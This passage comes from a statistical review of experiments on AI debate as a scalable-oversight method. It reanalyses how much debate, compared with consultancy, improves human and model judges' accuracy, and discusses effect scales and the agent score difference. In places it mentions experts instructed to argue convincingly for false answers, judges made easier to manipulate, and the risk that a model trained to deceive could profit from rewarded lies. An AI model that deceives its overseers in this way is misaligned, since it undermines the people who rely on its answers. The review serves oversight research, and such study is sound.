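Whether a result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests are grouped into a family. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons and divide them into separate families. The 3.3-point gain with the stronger judge (p = 0.008) passes in a family of the eight gains from the prompt and judge experiment. It would fail if all 30 or so comparisons formed one family, because at least nine of them have larger p-values, so its threshold would be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005. A family of five is reasonable for the claim that debate helped in three of five pairings.

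The earlier experiments have no such correction. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the proposed answers usually did as well as or better than judges who read speeches. In one debate format, two proposers each defended their own solution to a coding problem, and judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 39% after consultancy.

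The team later blamed that result on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the coding benchmark. By May they had dropped the format with two proposers and moved to new models and new coding problems. They had sound reasons, since unreliable answer keys make any judge look worse. But changing the design after disappointing results makes it more likely that a good result will appear by chance. The 14-point gain on 976 problems is too large to explain that way. The logic results could more easily be due to chance because each depends on 13 verdicts.

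### What the two null results rule out

A null result is informative only about effects the experiment could have detected. Elasky and colleagues give minimum detectable effects of 3.3 points for the gpt-oss pairing and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing, and they report no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points. The results clearly rule out 14-point gains for both pairings.

After the data are collected, the intervals are more useful than the minimum detectable effects. They exclude gains above 3.7 points for gpt-oss and above 3.1 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The gpt-oss interval includes 3.3, the significant gain for the larger Qwen pairing, which had a stronger judge. Debate could therefore have the same small benefit in both cases, even though the paper reports a gain for one and a null result for the other.

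Showing that debate makes no meaningful difference would take an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference too small to matter, then checks whether the 90% interval falls entirely within that margin of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method that fixes such margins beforehand. The recalculated 90% intervals are −0.5 to 3.3 points for gpt-oss and −2.9 to 2.5 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Both would pass with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 2.

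The logic-puzzle experiments could have missed even a fairly large benefit from debate. Their minimum detectable effects, recalculated from the intervals, are about 12 points for Gemini and 14 for Opus. If debate's true gain had been 5 points, both pairings would probably have been counted among those it did not help.

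## Judges compared with their own earlier answers (2025 and 2026)

In the Palaestra experiments, debate's gain depended on how well judges did without a critic, which depended on the prompt. Two experiments with human judges use a different baseline, the answer each judge gave before the debate began. Judges were 7 points more accurate after the debate in one experiment and 16 points more accurate in the other. Their accuracy hardly changed after a consultancy.

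This is fairly good evidence that debate helped these judges, but weaker evidence that it helped them more than a consultant did, especially in the second experiment, where the two groups started ten points apart.

### What a first answer controls for

In a before-and-after design, judges pick one of two answers and rate their confidence, read a debate or question a consultant, and then answer again. The gain is the share of judges who switch from the wrong answer to the right one, minus the share who switch the other way.

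Earlier experiments estimated what judges already knew with a separate direct-answering condition. When every judge gives a first answer, a well-informed judge or an easy question raises both the first and final scores, so the effect mostly cancels out when the gain is calculated. The design also shows how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A 10-point gain could mean that judges corrected 10% of all verdicts and spoiled none, or corrected 30% and spoiled 20%.

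Comparing judges with their own first answers doesn't control for anything else that happens between the two answers. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that repeating a task can itself change people's scores. A judge who is asked twice may reconsider, or may keep the first answer to be consistent. Neither experiment included a group that answered twice with nothing in between.

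Regression toward the average is another problem. If people are guessing between two answers and a group happens to get 41% right, the same group would be expected to get 50% on a fresh set of guesses. Real judges don't guess afresh, so the effect is usually smaller. Let μ be the average first score for judges of this kind, x the group's own first score, and r the correlation between a person's two answers when nothing happens in between. The expected second score is then

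μ + r(x − μ).

With μ at 49% and x at 41%, the group would rise by 4 points if r were 0.5 and by about 1.6 if r were 0.8. A comparison group that also answers twice deals with both problems if the analyst compares the two groups directly.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong prior beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a recruitment site, and kept 68. Half held mainstream scientific views of COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

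The judges assessed 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and could cite web pages from a pool that included misinformation. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, for 448 sessions in each format. The table gives recalculated intervals, which assume that sessions are independent.

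| Judges and format | Sessions | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 6.9 (0.6 to 13.2) |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 (−15.5 to 0.5) |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 6.9 (−0.1 to 14.0) |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 5.0 (−2.8 to 12.7) |

The abstract gives debate's improvement as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Relative to their own first answers, the two groups gained the same amount from debate, but consultancy affected them differently.

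Mainstream judges usually gave up a correct first answer when a consultant argued against it. They kept it in 30 of 76 cases, while sceptics kept it in 39 of 64 (both counts recalculated). Rahman and colleagues can show this only because they recorded the judges' first answers.

The evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy differs between mainstream and sceptical judges is weak. Subtracting the change after consultancy from the change after debate gives debate an advantage of 14.4 points among mainstream judges and 2.0 among sceptics. These advantages differ by 12.4 points, with a recalculated interval of −2 to 27. Rahman and colleagues tested the same question with a mixed-effects model and also found no significant difference (p = 0.13).

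Across all judges, debate's advantage is 10.0 points (4 to 16) on final answers and 8.3 points (1 to 16) on changes from earlier answers. Clustering by judge and claim would widen these intervals somewhat. For the sceptics' 4.7-point result, the main text gives p = 0.2, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The recalculated value is about 0.3, much closer to the main text's figure.

A more serious problem is that all the consultancies came before the debates. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group who had already practised questioning an AI about COVID-19.

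The first answers only partly address whether selecting judges affected the results. They were about as accurate in both phases (61.4% and 63.2%), so the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But first answers measure knowledge, and the researchers selected for careful reasoning, which matters mainly once the arguments begin. If, for example, the 17 judges who left did a quarter of the consultancies and scored 10 points below the others, removing them would raise accuracy after consultancy from 60% to 62.5% and reduce debate's lead from 10 points to 7.5. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

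Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one (recalculated figures). At those rates, consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. For the NYU judges, the equivalent threshold is 86%.

### One debate per person

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided practice effects by showing each person a single debate or consultancy. They wrote 100 questions on 10 scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

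Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to balance people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the topic. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up on it. After three rounds of argument, they chose again.

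The paper describes five human experiments with 507 people in total, but the group sizes in its results add up to 493. In the main debate condition (92 judges), accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy (80 judges), it went from 51.25% to 48.75% (p = 1.0). All four percentages match whole numbers of judges.

Two of the other experiments also began with an ordinary debate. Judges read it and answered again alone before discussing the question with other people or with two AI models. These pre-discussion answers provide two more measurements of the effect of debate. The table adds them to the main comparison, with recalculated counts and intervals.

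| Condition | Judges | Before | After | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 16.3 (7 to 26) |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 11.0 (3 to 19) |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 3.8 (−7 to 14) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 | 10.2 (5 to 16) |
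| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 (−17 to 12) |

The headline gain is the largest of the three and comes from the group with the lowest starting accuracy. Regression toward the mean would produce this pattern, although differences this large between the groups could also be chance. The combined gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of how much debate helped these judges, and its interval is well above zero.

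Carro and colleagues also report in the abstract that confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. They calculated this by sorting people from the same three experiments into groups of three afterwards, so it isn't an independent replication.

Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved their judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

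### Whether the two changes differ

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because the change in accuracy was significant for debate but not for consultancy. That doesn't show that the two changes differ from each other, and the same problem applies to the trends in the NYU training experiment.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe the same mistake in a trial of an anti-ageing cream. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with a placebo (p = 0.11). The trial's investigators took this as proof that the cream worked, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

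Suppose two treatments are equally effective and each before-and-after test has power P. The chance that exactly one test is significant is

2P(1 − P).

This error rate reaches 50% when P is one half, ten times the 5% the researcher intended. Something similar could have happened here. If debate and consultancy had both truly raised accuracy by 10 points, and judges changed their minds as often as they did in the experiment, exactly one of the two tests would have been significant about half the time, before any correction for multiple tests.

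Very different p-values can come from similar effects. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Recalculation gives p ≈ 0.28 for the difference between their estimates.

Carro and colleagues list a direct test of changes among their methods but report no result from it for human debate against consultancy. The counts are enough to run one. Analysts can compare final answers, compare changes, or choose something in between. All of these have the form

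(difference in final scores) − b × (difference in first scores).

Setting b to 0 ignores the first answers, and setting it to 1 compares the changes from first to final answer. Bland and Altman recommend a regression that estimates b from the data. Here b is 0.36, so within the same condition, judges whose first answer was right were about 36 percentage points more likely to end with the right answer than judges whose first answer was wrong. The results below are recalculated.

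| Comparison of 92 debate and 80 consultancy judges | b | Debate's lead in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 0 | 8.9 (−6 to 24) | 0.24 |
| Final answers, adjusted for first answers | 0.36 | 12.4 (−2 to 27) | 0.09 |
| Changes | 1 | 18.8 (2 to 36) | 0.03 |

The three estimates differ because the debate group started 10 points lower. If that was bad luck, the group would have recovered some of the gap anyway, and comparing changes counts all of the recovery as an effect of debate. Comparing final answers has the opposite bias, because the debate group's lower start pulls down its final score. The adjusted estimate is the most reasonable of the three, and it isn't significant. The test of changes is significant on its own, but it wouldn't be after a correction as strict as the one Carro and colleagues applied to their other tests. For debate's before-and-after gain, they report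 p = .028 after correction, while an uncorrected exact test gives p ≈ 0.003.

The starting gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19). *On trial outcomes measured at baseline and after follow-up* notes that such imbalances happen in small randomized trials and needn't cause concern. But the paper reporting this experiment describes random assignment to questions within a topic, not to debate or consultancy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People with mistaken general beliefs made up 49% of the debate group and 40% of the consultancy group. Among them, first answers were right 20% of the time in the debate group and 38% in the consultancy group, a difference that accounts for most of the starting gap. Average pay was also higher for debate, at £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48.

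Using all 324 debate judges nearly removes the starting gap, so the choice of b matters much less. Debate then leads consultancy by 9.9 points on final answers (−2 to 22) and 12.7 points on changes (−3 to 28). Both estimates are close to the 10-point leads in the NYU study, the human experiment by Khan and colleagues, and the COVID-19 experiment. But both ranges include zero, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that debate beats consultancy.

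Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 80 consultancy judges, so adding more of them would reduce it most. To detect a true 10-point lead with 80% power, an experiment would need about 390 judges in each condition if it compared final answers, 340 if it adjusted for first answers, and 510 if it compared changes from first to final answer. Comparing changes requires more judges because a change includes the noise in both answers. If each answer has variance σ², the change has variance 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two answers. This is smaller than σ² only if r is above 0.5, and r was about 0.36 in these data. Carro and colleagues planned for at least 200 people across all five conditions, based on a different test with a medium-sized effect.

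A future experiment should also randomize people between formats, use sessions of similar length, and include a group that answers twice without help. In this experiment, judges read up to 600 words from the debaters but only 300 from a consultant. Being able to question the consultant may have partly made up for the difference.

### Model judges start with less to correct

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The models' first answers were much more accurate than people's, probably because the models had learned the facts in training. The table shows results for the five proprietary models with no assigned belief.

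| Judge | Before | After | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | .068 |

A judge who starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points, so the share of mistakes corrected is a fairer way to compare models with people than the size of the gain. By recalculation, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes (43%) and changed 2 of its 168 right answers to wrong ones (1%). The 324 people corrected 35% of their mistakes and changed 16% of their right answers to wrong ones. On these measures, GPT-5.2 made better use of the debates than people did, which doesn't fit the paper's title. Claude Sonnet 4's results do fit the title, since it corrected 5 of 28 mistakes and changed 17 of 162 right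 answers to wrong ones.

The statistical significance of GPT-5.2's gain is doubtful because the test counts each of the 198 judgments separately, even though most debates were judged twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. The DeepMind team averaged the two orders first.

Claude Sonnet 4's results also show why separate tests mislead. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy (p = .041) and 6.3 points after debate (p = .068), so only the fall after consultancy counts as significant. The two falls differ by 1.5 points, with a recalculated interval of about −6 to 9.

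Three small open models became less accurate after debate. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of this was position bias. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

To give models more to correct, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, both significantly, while the other three proprietary models changed little. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told to answer from their assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

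### What ten topics can show about an eleventh

The intervals for human judges show how much the results might vary with different people. Developers also want to know whether debate would help on new topics, and they can't learn that by recruiting more judges.

The DeepMind team's five closed tasks had the same limitation. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes it in brain imaging, where many researchers use small sets of images or words, and *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes it in psychology.

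Suppose the true gain from debate varies between topics with standard deviation τ. With k topics and n judges spread evenly over them, the standard error of the average gain is about

√(τ²/k + s²/n),

where s is the standard deviation of one judge's change, about 47 points in the main debate condition. The table gives recalculated standard errors for ten topics.

| Variation between topics (τ) | 92 judges | 500 judges | 5,000 judges |
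|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 points | 5.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 points | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

If τ, the standard deviation of the gain across topics, were 20 points, increasing the number of judges from 500 to 5,000 would hardly reduce the standard error. Even with 500 judges, doubling the number of topics would reduce it by more than a quarter. The main condition has only about nine judges per topic, so the gain on a single topic has a standard error of about 16 points, which is too large to estimate τ well. Using the 324 debate judges would reduce that to about 9 points, and Carro and colleagues have published their data. A simple check would be to count the topics on which accuracy rose. With ten topics, a sign test is significant only if accuracy changes in the same direction on at least nine.

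In all ten topics, the true general statement is that a technology exists or that scientists have made a particular advance, and the false one is that they haven't. The formula also doesn't account for this similarity. The debaters had to argue in line with those general statements, so a debate that only made a judge more willing to believe in technological progress would improve the judge's accuracy on all ten topics, but reduce it on topics where the claimed advance hasn't happened. Adding topics of that second kind would test for this better than adding more like the first ten.

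Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to new questions within a topic by having 89 people answer a different question on the same subject after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% in the main condition, and the researchers suggest that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, and the interval for the 58.4%, from 49% to 67%, includes chance. People who carried over only a general belief in progress would also have done well on this test.

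The COVID-19 experiment used more claims (121), so it gives better evidence of how debate would work on other COVID-19 claims of the same kind. But it covers only one controversy, so it can't show how results vary between topics. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

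## The results on common scales

In four experiments, human judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy. But accuracy after consultancy ranged from 49% to 78%, so this similar gain eliminated between 19% and 45% of the judges' mistakes. Stating the gain in other ways can change which experiment appears to have the larger effect.

### Points, errors and odds

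Let D be judge accuracy after debate and C the accuracy in the comparison condition. Three common measures use only these two numbers:

gain in points = D − C

share of errors removed = (D − C) / (1 − C)

odds ratio = [D / (1 − D)] / [C / (1 − C)]

The table applies them to debate's gains over assigned consultancy. The last two columns are recalculated from the published accuracies.

| Experiment | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
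|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 74% | 84% | 10 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% | 88% | 10 | 45% | 2.1 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 54% | 76% | 22 | 48% | 2.7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% | 10 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, all three debate groups | 49% | 59% | 10 | 19% | 1.5 |

**Percentage points** are the easiest scale to interpret, since a 10-point gain means ten fewer mistakes per hundred questions. But they don't show the starting accuracy, which limits the possible gain. A judge who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

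**The share of errors removed** takes starting accuracy into account. In the 2024 experiment, the model judge gained more than twice as many points from debate as the human judges did, but debate removed nearly the same share of errors for both. Compared with direct answering instead, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, which removed 70% of the human judges' errors and 54% of the model's.

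This measure does not show how many errors were avoidable. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates to questions with a false premise or a wrong official answer, which better arguments would not fix. The measure also makes small changes look large when accuracy is already high, since going from 98% to 99% removes half the errors.

**The odds ratio** compares the odds of a correct verdict, which were 5.25 to 1 in the NYU debates and about 2.8 to 1 in the consultancies. The ratio is about 1.8, but judges were only 1.14 times as likely to be right in the debates (84% against 74%). People often confuse these two ratios. The same odds ratio can also mean very different gains in percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 67%, but from 95% to only 97.4%.

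Regression models often use odds because predictions then stay between 0% and 100%. In the mixed-effects model of the NYU data, debate was 0.7 log-odds ahead, an odds ratio of about 2.0 for a typical judge. The reconstructed verdict counts give 1.9. Averaging over judges or questions of different difficulty tends to move an odds ratio toward 1. For example, if debate doubled the odds on two equally common types of question, accuracy might rise from 50% to 67% on one and from 95% to 97.4% on the other. The combined odds ratio would then be 1.7.

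These conversions do not reduce a result's uncertainty. If all judgments are independent, the recalculated interval for the NYU result is 1% to 64% of errors removed, or an odds ratio of 1.0 to 3.6. For human judges in the 2024 experiment, it is 26% to 59%, or an odds ratio of 1.4 to 2.9.

### The share of the gap closed

A fourth measure asks how far an arrangement takes the judge from direct answering toward the expert ceiling. With P for judge accuracy under that arrangement, N for direct answering and E for the ceiling, it is

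share of gap closed = (P − N) / (E − N).

Khan and colleagues measure how much of the gap between a judge's accuracy when answering directly and its accuracy with the full story is closed by each protocol, which they call performance gap recovered. Their model judge scored 48% when answering directly and 92.5% with the full story, a gap of 44.5 points. Debate closed 28 of those points, or 63%, and consultancy closed 6, or about 13%.

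A modest gain can look large when it is reported as a share of a small gap. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment on mathematics, debate closed 45% of the gap, but this was only 2.1 of 4.7 points, or about 8% of the solver's errors. Even the narrowest interval for that gain, 0.2 to 4.0 points, corresponds to 4% to 85% of the gap.

The share of the gap closed also changes when the ceiling moves. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy closed less of the gap when the judge was a more capable model. Some of that decline is arithmetic, because a more capable judge does better with the full story, which raises the ceiling. Accuracy after consultancy improved little, so consultancy could close a smaller share of the gap without making any judge less accurate.

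The 89% ceiling for human judges is uncertain because it comes from a less strictly filtered set of questions. The table shows the recalculated shares for several possible ceilings, with direct answering at 60%.

| Assumed human ceiling | Gap closed by debate | Gap closed by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 92.5% | 86% | 55% |
| 95% | 80% | 51% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

If the human ceiling is 89%, debate appears to do almost as well as reading the story, but if it is 95%, a fifth of the gap remains. Raising the human ceiling from 89% to 90% lowers the share of the gap that debate closes by about 3 points, whereas raising the model's ceiling by one point lowers its share by only 1.4. Small errors in the assumed human ceiling matter a great deal because human debate accuracy is so close to it.

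The 89% is almost certainly too low. Majority votes among human judges reached 98% in static debates, which would close 131% of the gap.

The NYU ceiling of 92.5% is also an estimate. After each session, debaters rated how correct the official answer was on a five-point scale. They chose the middle rating, "ambiguous", 10% of the time and the two lowest ratings 3% of the time. Michael and colleagues counted each ambiguous answer as half right. They note that the true ceiling may be higher, because a debater can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended even when the debater disagrees with it.

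The NYU study had no direct-answering condition, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. If we take 50% as the starting point and 92.5% as the ceiling, debate closed about 80% of the gap between them and consultancy closed 56%.

### How 74% accuracy can score worse than a coin flip

Unlike the measures so far, the NYU judges' score depends on their stated probabilities:

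score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, compared with −1 for saying 50% and stopping immediately.

Consultancy judges scored slightly worse than a coin flip on average even before the deduction for extra rounds, which Michael and colleagues blame for the below-coin-flip result. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the deduction was at most about 0.20 points, compared with 0.14 in debates. Without it, the averages would be about −1.04 for consultancies and −0.76 for debates. The deduction therefore explains less than 0.1 of the 0.35-point difference between the conditions.

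The main reason is the penalty for confident mistakes. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.64. The table gives calculated scores for a judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports the same confidence.

| Reported confidence | Score before deduction | Score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | −0.83 | −1.03 |
| 90% | −0.98 | −1.18 |
| 95% | −1.18 | −1.38 |
| 99% | −1.74 | −1.94 |

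A judge who always reports 99% must be right 85% of the time to match a coin flip, before any deduction. Even a judge who correctly reports 74% every time scores below −1 after four rounds. Real judges can do better than the first row by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, if their confidence is accurate.

The NYU judges' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch by grouping verdicts by stated confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It was 0.17 (17 percentage points) in human consultancies and 0.11 in human debates. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

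The COVID-19 experiment shows the same pattern. Judges were right after 60% of consultancies, yet their Brier score of 0.335 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates, they were right 70% of the time, and their Brier score of 0.231 was only slightly better than 0.25.

The Brier score limits the penalty for one mistake to 1, but the log score has no limit, so a few verdicts can dominate its average. Putting 1% on the correct answer instead of 50% lowers that verdict's log score by 5.64 points and the average over 96 consultancies by about 0.06. Six such mistakes would produce the whole difference in average log score between human debate and human consultancy. That difference is useful evidence that debate reduced confident mistakes, but it may be less stable than the difference in accuracy.

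### How much an expert gains by telling the truth

If judges' verdicts will supply the reward in training, developers also need to know whether an expert earns more by defending the correct answer. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring this with the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_T) − log(p_F).

Here p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer after an expert argues for it, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false answer after an expert argues for that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. If a judge gives a truthful expert's answer 80% and a lying expert's answer 60%, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. If a judge believes every expert completely, the difference is zero, because a lying expert scores as well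 as a truthful one.

Sudhir and colleagues use that credulous judge to show a flaw in accuracy as a measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always accepted its answer would therefore be over 90% accurate without supervising the model at all. They see the same problem in open consultancy, since future models may not choose answers the way current ones do.

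They also object to assigned consultancy as a baseline. They argue that beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. They consider this result worthwhile but say it doesn't help researchers find the best protocol. They also argue that judge accuracy matches their measure in simultaneous debate but not in consultancy, so the usual comparison between the two is incorrect.

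That last argument depends on how the expert is scored. For their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues replaced logarithms with Brier scores, and the formula they print for this version simplifies to

2(p_T − p_F).

When a consultant defends each answer equally often, the judge's average probability on the correct answer is (1 + p_T − p_F)/2, and the same expression holds for debate. Average probability therefore ranks assigned consultancy and debate in the same order as the agent score difference does. The logarithmic version of that difference can give a different ranking. For example, suppose one judge gives truthful experts 90% and lying experts 70%, while another gives them 30% and 10%. Both differences are 20 percentage points, but the log differences are 0.25 and 1.10.

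The right scale depends on the reward used in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared rewarding debaters with the judge's confidence, its logarithm and its log-odds. Models trained on plain confidence, which corresponds to the linear scale, narrowly beat the others, winning 58% to 59% of debates against them.

Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the stronger models could use a calculator in some runs. In their Propaganda condition, the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. The last column is recalculated from the printed Brier formula.

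| Condition | Agent score difference (maximum 2) | Average probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over direct answering was only 3 to 5 points of probability, and the results table gives no confidence intervals. If the difference had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, 100 questions would give a confidence interval of about plus or minus 5 points.

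Consultancy did far worse than Propaganda, and Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the expert made the judge easier to manipulate. But the two conditions also used different instructions. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Propaganda experts received the debate instructions, which said that an opponent would argue the other side. Running both conditions with the same instructions would show whether the questioning was responsible. In the 2024 experiment on hidden stories, judges who asked more questions did better in consultancy.

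The benchmark provides even weaker evidence about more capable experts. Sudhir and colleagues fitted a line relating the agent score difference to the expert's expected score across five expert setups built from three models. The slope was positive for every version of debate. For consultancy, it ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 depending on the number of turns and who spoke first, which suggests that five setups are too few to establish a trend.

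The measure also requires models to argue convincingly for answers that the experimenters know are false. If the models lie badly, the measure understates how much a model trained to deceive could gain by lying. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting the worst result as well as the average, because one rewarded lie could cause serious harm.

### The gains side by side

The table groups the main gains by what the researchers compared debate with. For Elasky and colleagues, it gives the accuracy gains and intervals they reported. The other intervals were recalculated assuming that judgments are independent, so most are probably too narrow.

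| Experiment | Who chose the positions | Judges | Questions | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with assigned consultancy** | | | | |
| Michael and colleagues | Experimenters | 19 people | About 107 for debate, 61 for consultancy | 10 (0 to 21) |
| Khan and colleagues | Experimenters | 21 people | 47 | 10 (5 to 15) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Experimenters | 68 people, 51 of them in debates | 121 | 10 (4 to 16) |
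| Carro and colleagues | Experimenters | 324 people for debate, 80 for consultancy | 100 | 10 (−2 to 22) |
| Khan and colleagues | Experimenters | GPT-4-Turbo | Probably 400 | 22 (16 to 28) |
| NYU training experiment | Experimenters | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 433 | 9 (5 to 13) |
| **Compared with double consultancy** | | | | |
| NYU training experiment | Experimenters | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 433 | 1.5 (−2.6 to 5.5) |
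| **Compared with direct answering** | | | | |
| Khan and colleagues | Experimenters | About 20 people | 47 for debate, 24 for direct answering | 28 (23 to 33) |
| Khan and colleagues | Experimenters | GPT-4-Turbo | Probably 400 | 28 (21 to 34) |
| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | Experimenters | GPT-3.5 | 640 | About 4 (0 to 8) |
| **Compared with open consultancy** | | | | |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Experts | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
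| Elasky and colleagues, code | Experts | gpt-oss-20B | 976 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Experts | Qwen3-4B | 976 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Elasky and colleagues, logic | Experts | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Elasky and colleagues, logic | Experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| **Compared with training without a critic** | | | | |
| Google DeepMind, mathematics | Solver | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Seven training runs | 2.1 in solver accuracy (0.2 to 4.0) |

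The GPT-3.5 row assumes that debate changed a quarter of the verdicts, and the NYU training rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between conditions.

The four gains for human judges over assigned consultancy can be compared, since the consultant was wrong about half the time in each experiment. The experiments still differ in the experts' skill and in how much the judges already knew, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the gains. The two gains for model judges in the same group, 22 and 9 points, are harder to compare because the NYU team had fine-tuned its judge to trust consultants less, which probably raised the consultancy score.

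Gains over assigned consultancy can't be compared with gains over open consultancy, even after conversion to another scale. Debate cut errors by about 38% for both the NYU judges and the Qwen3.5-35B judge. But the NYU consultants were wrong half the time, while the Qwen proposer was wrong on about a quarter of the problems and its critic was free to agree with it.

The gains over direct answering can't be compared across kinds of task either, because the judges in the 2024 experiment couldn't see the story, while GPT-3.5 could see the whole problem on the closed tasks. The DeepMind training gain differs from every other row because it measures the solver's accuracy rather than a judge's.
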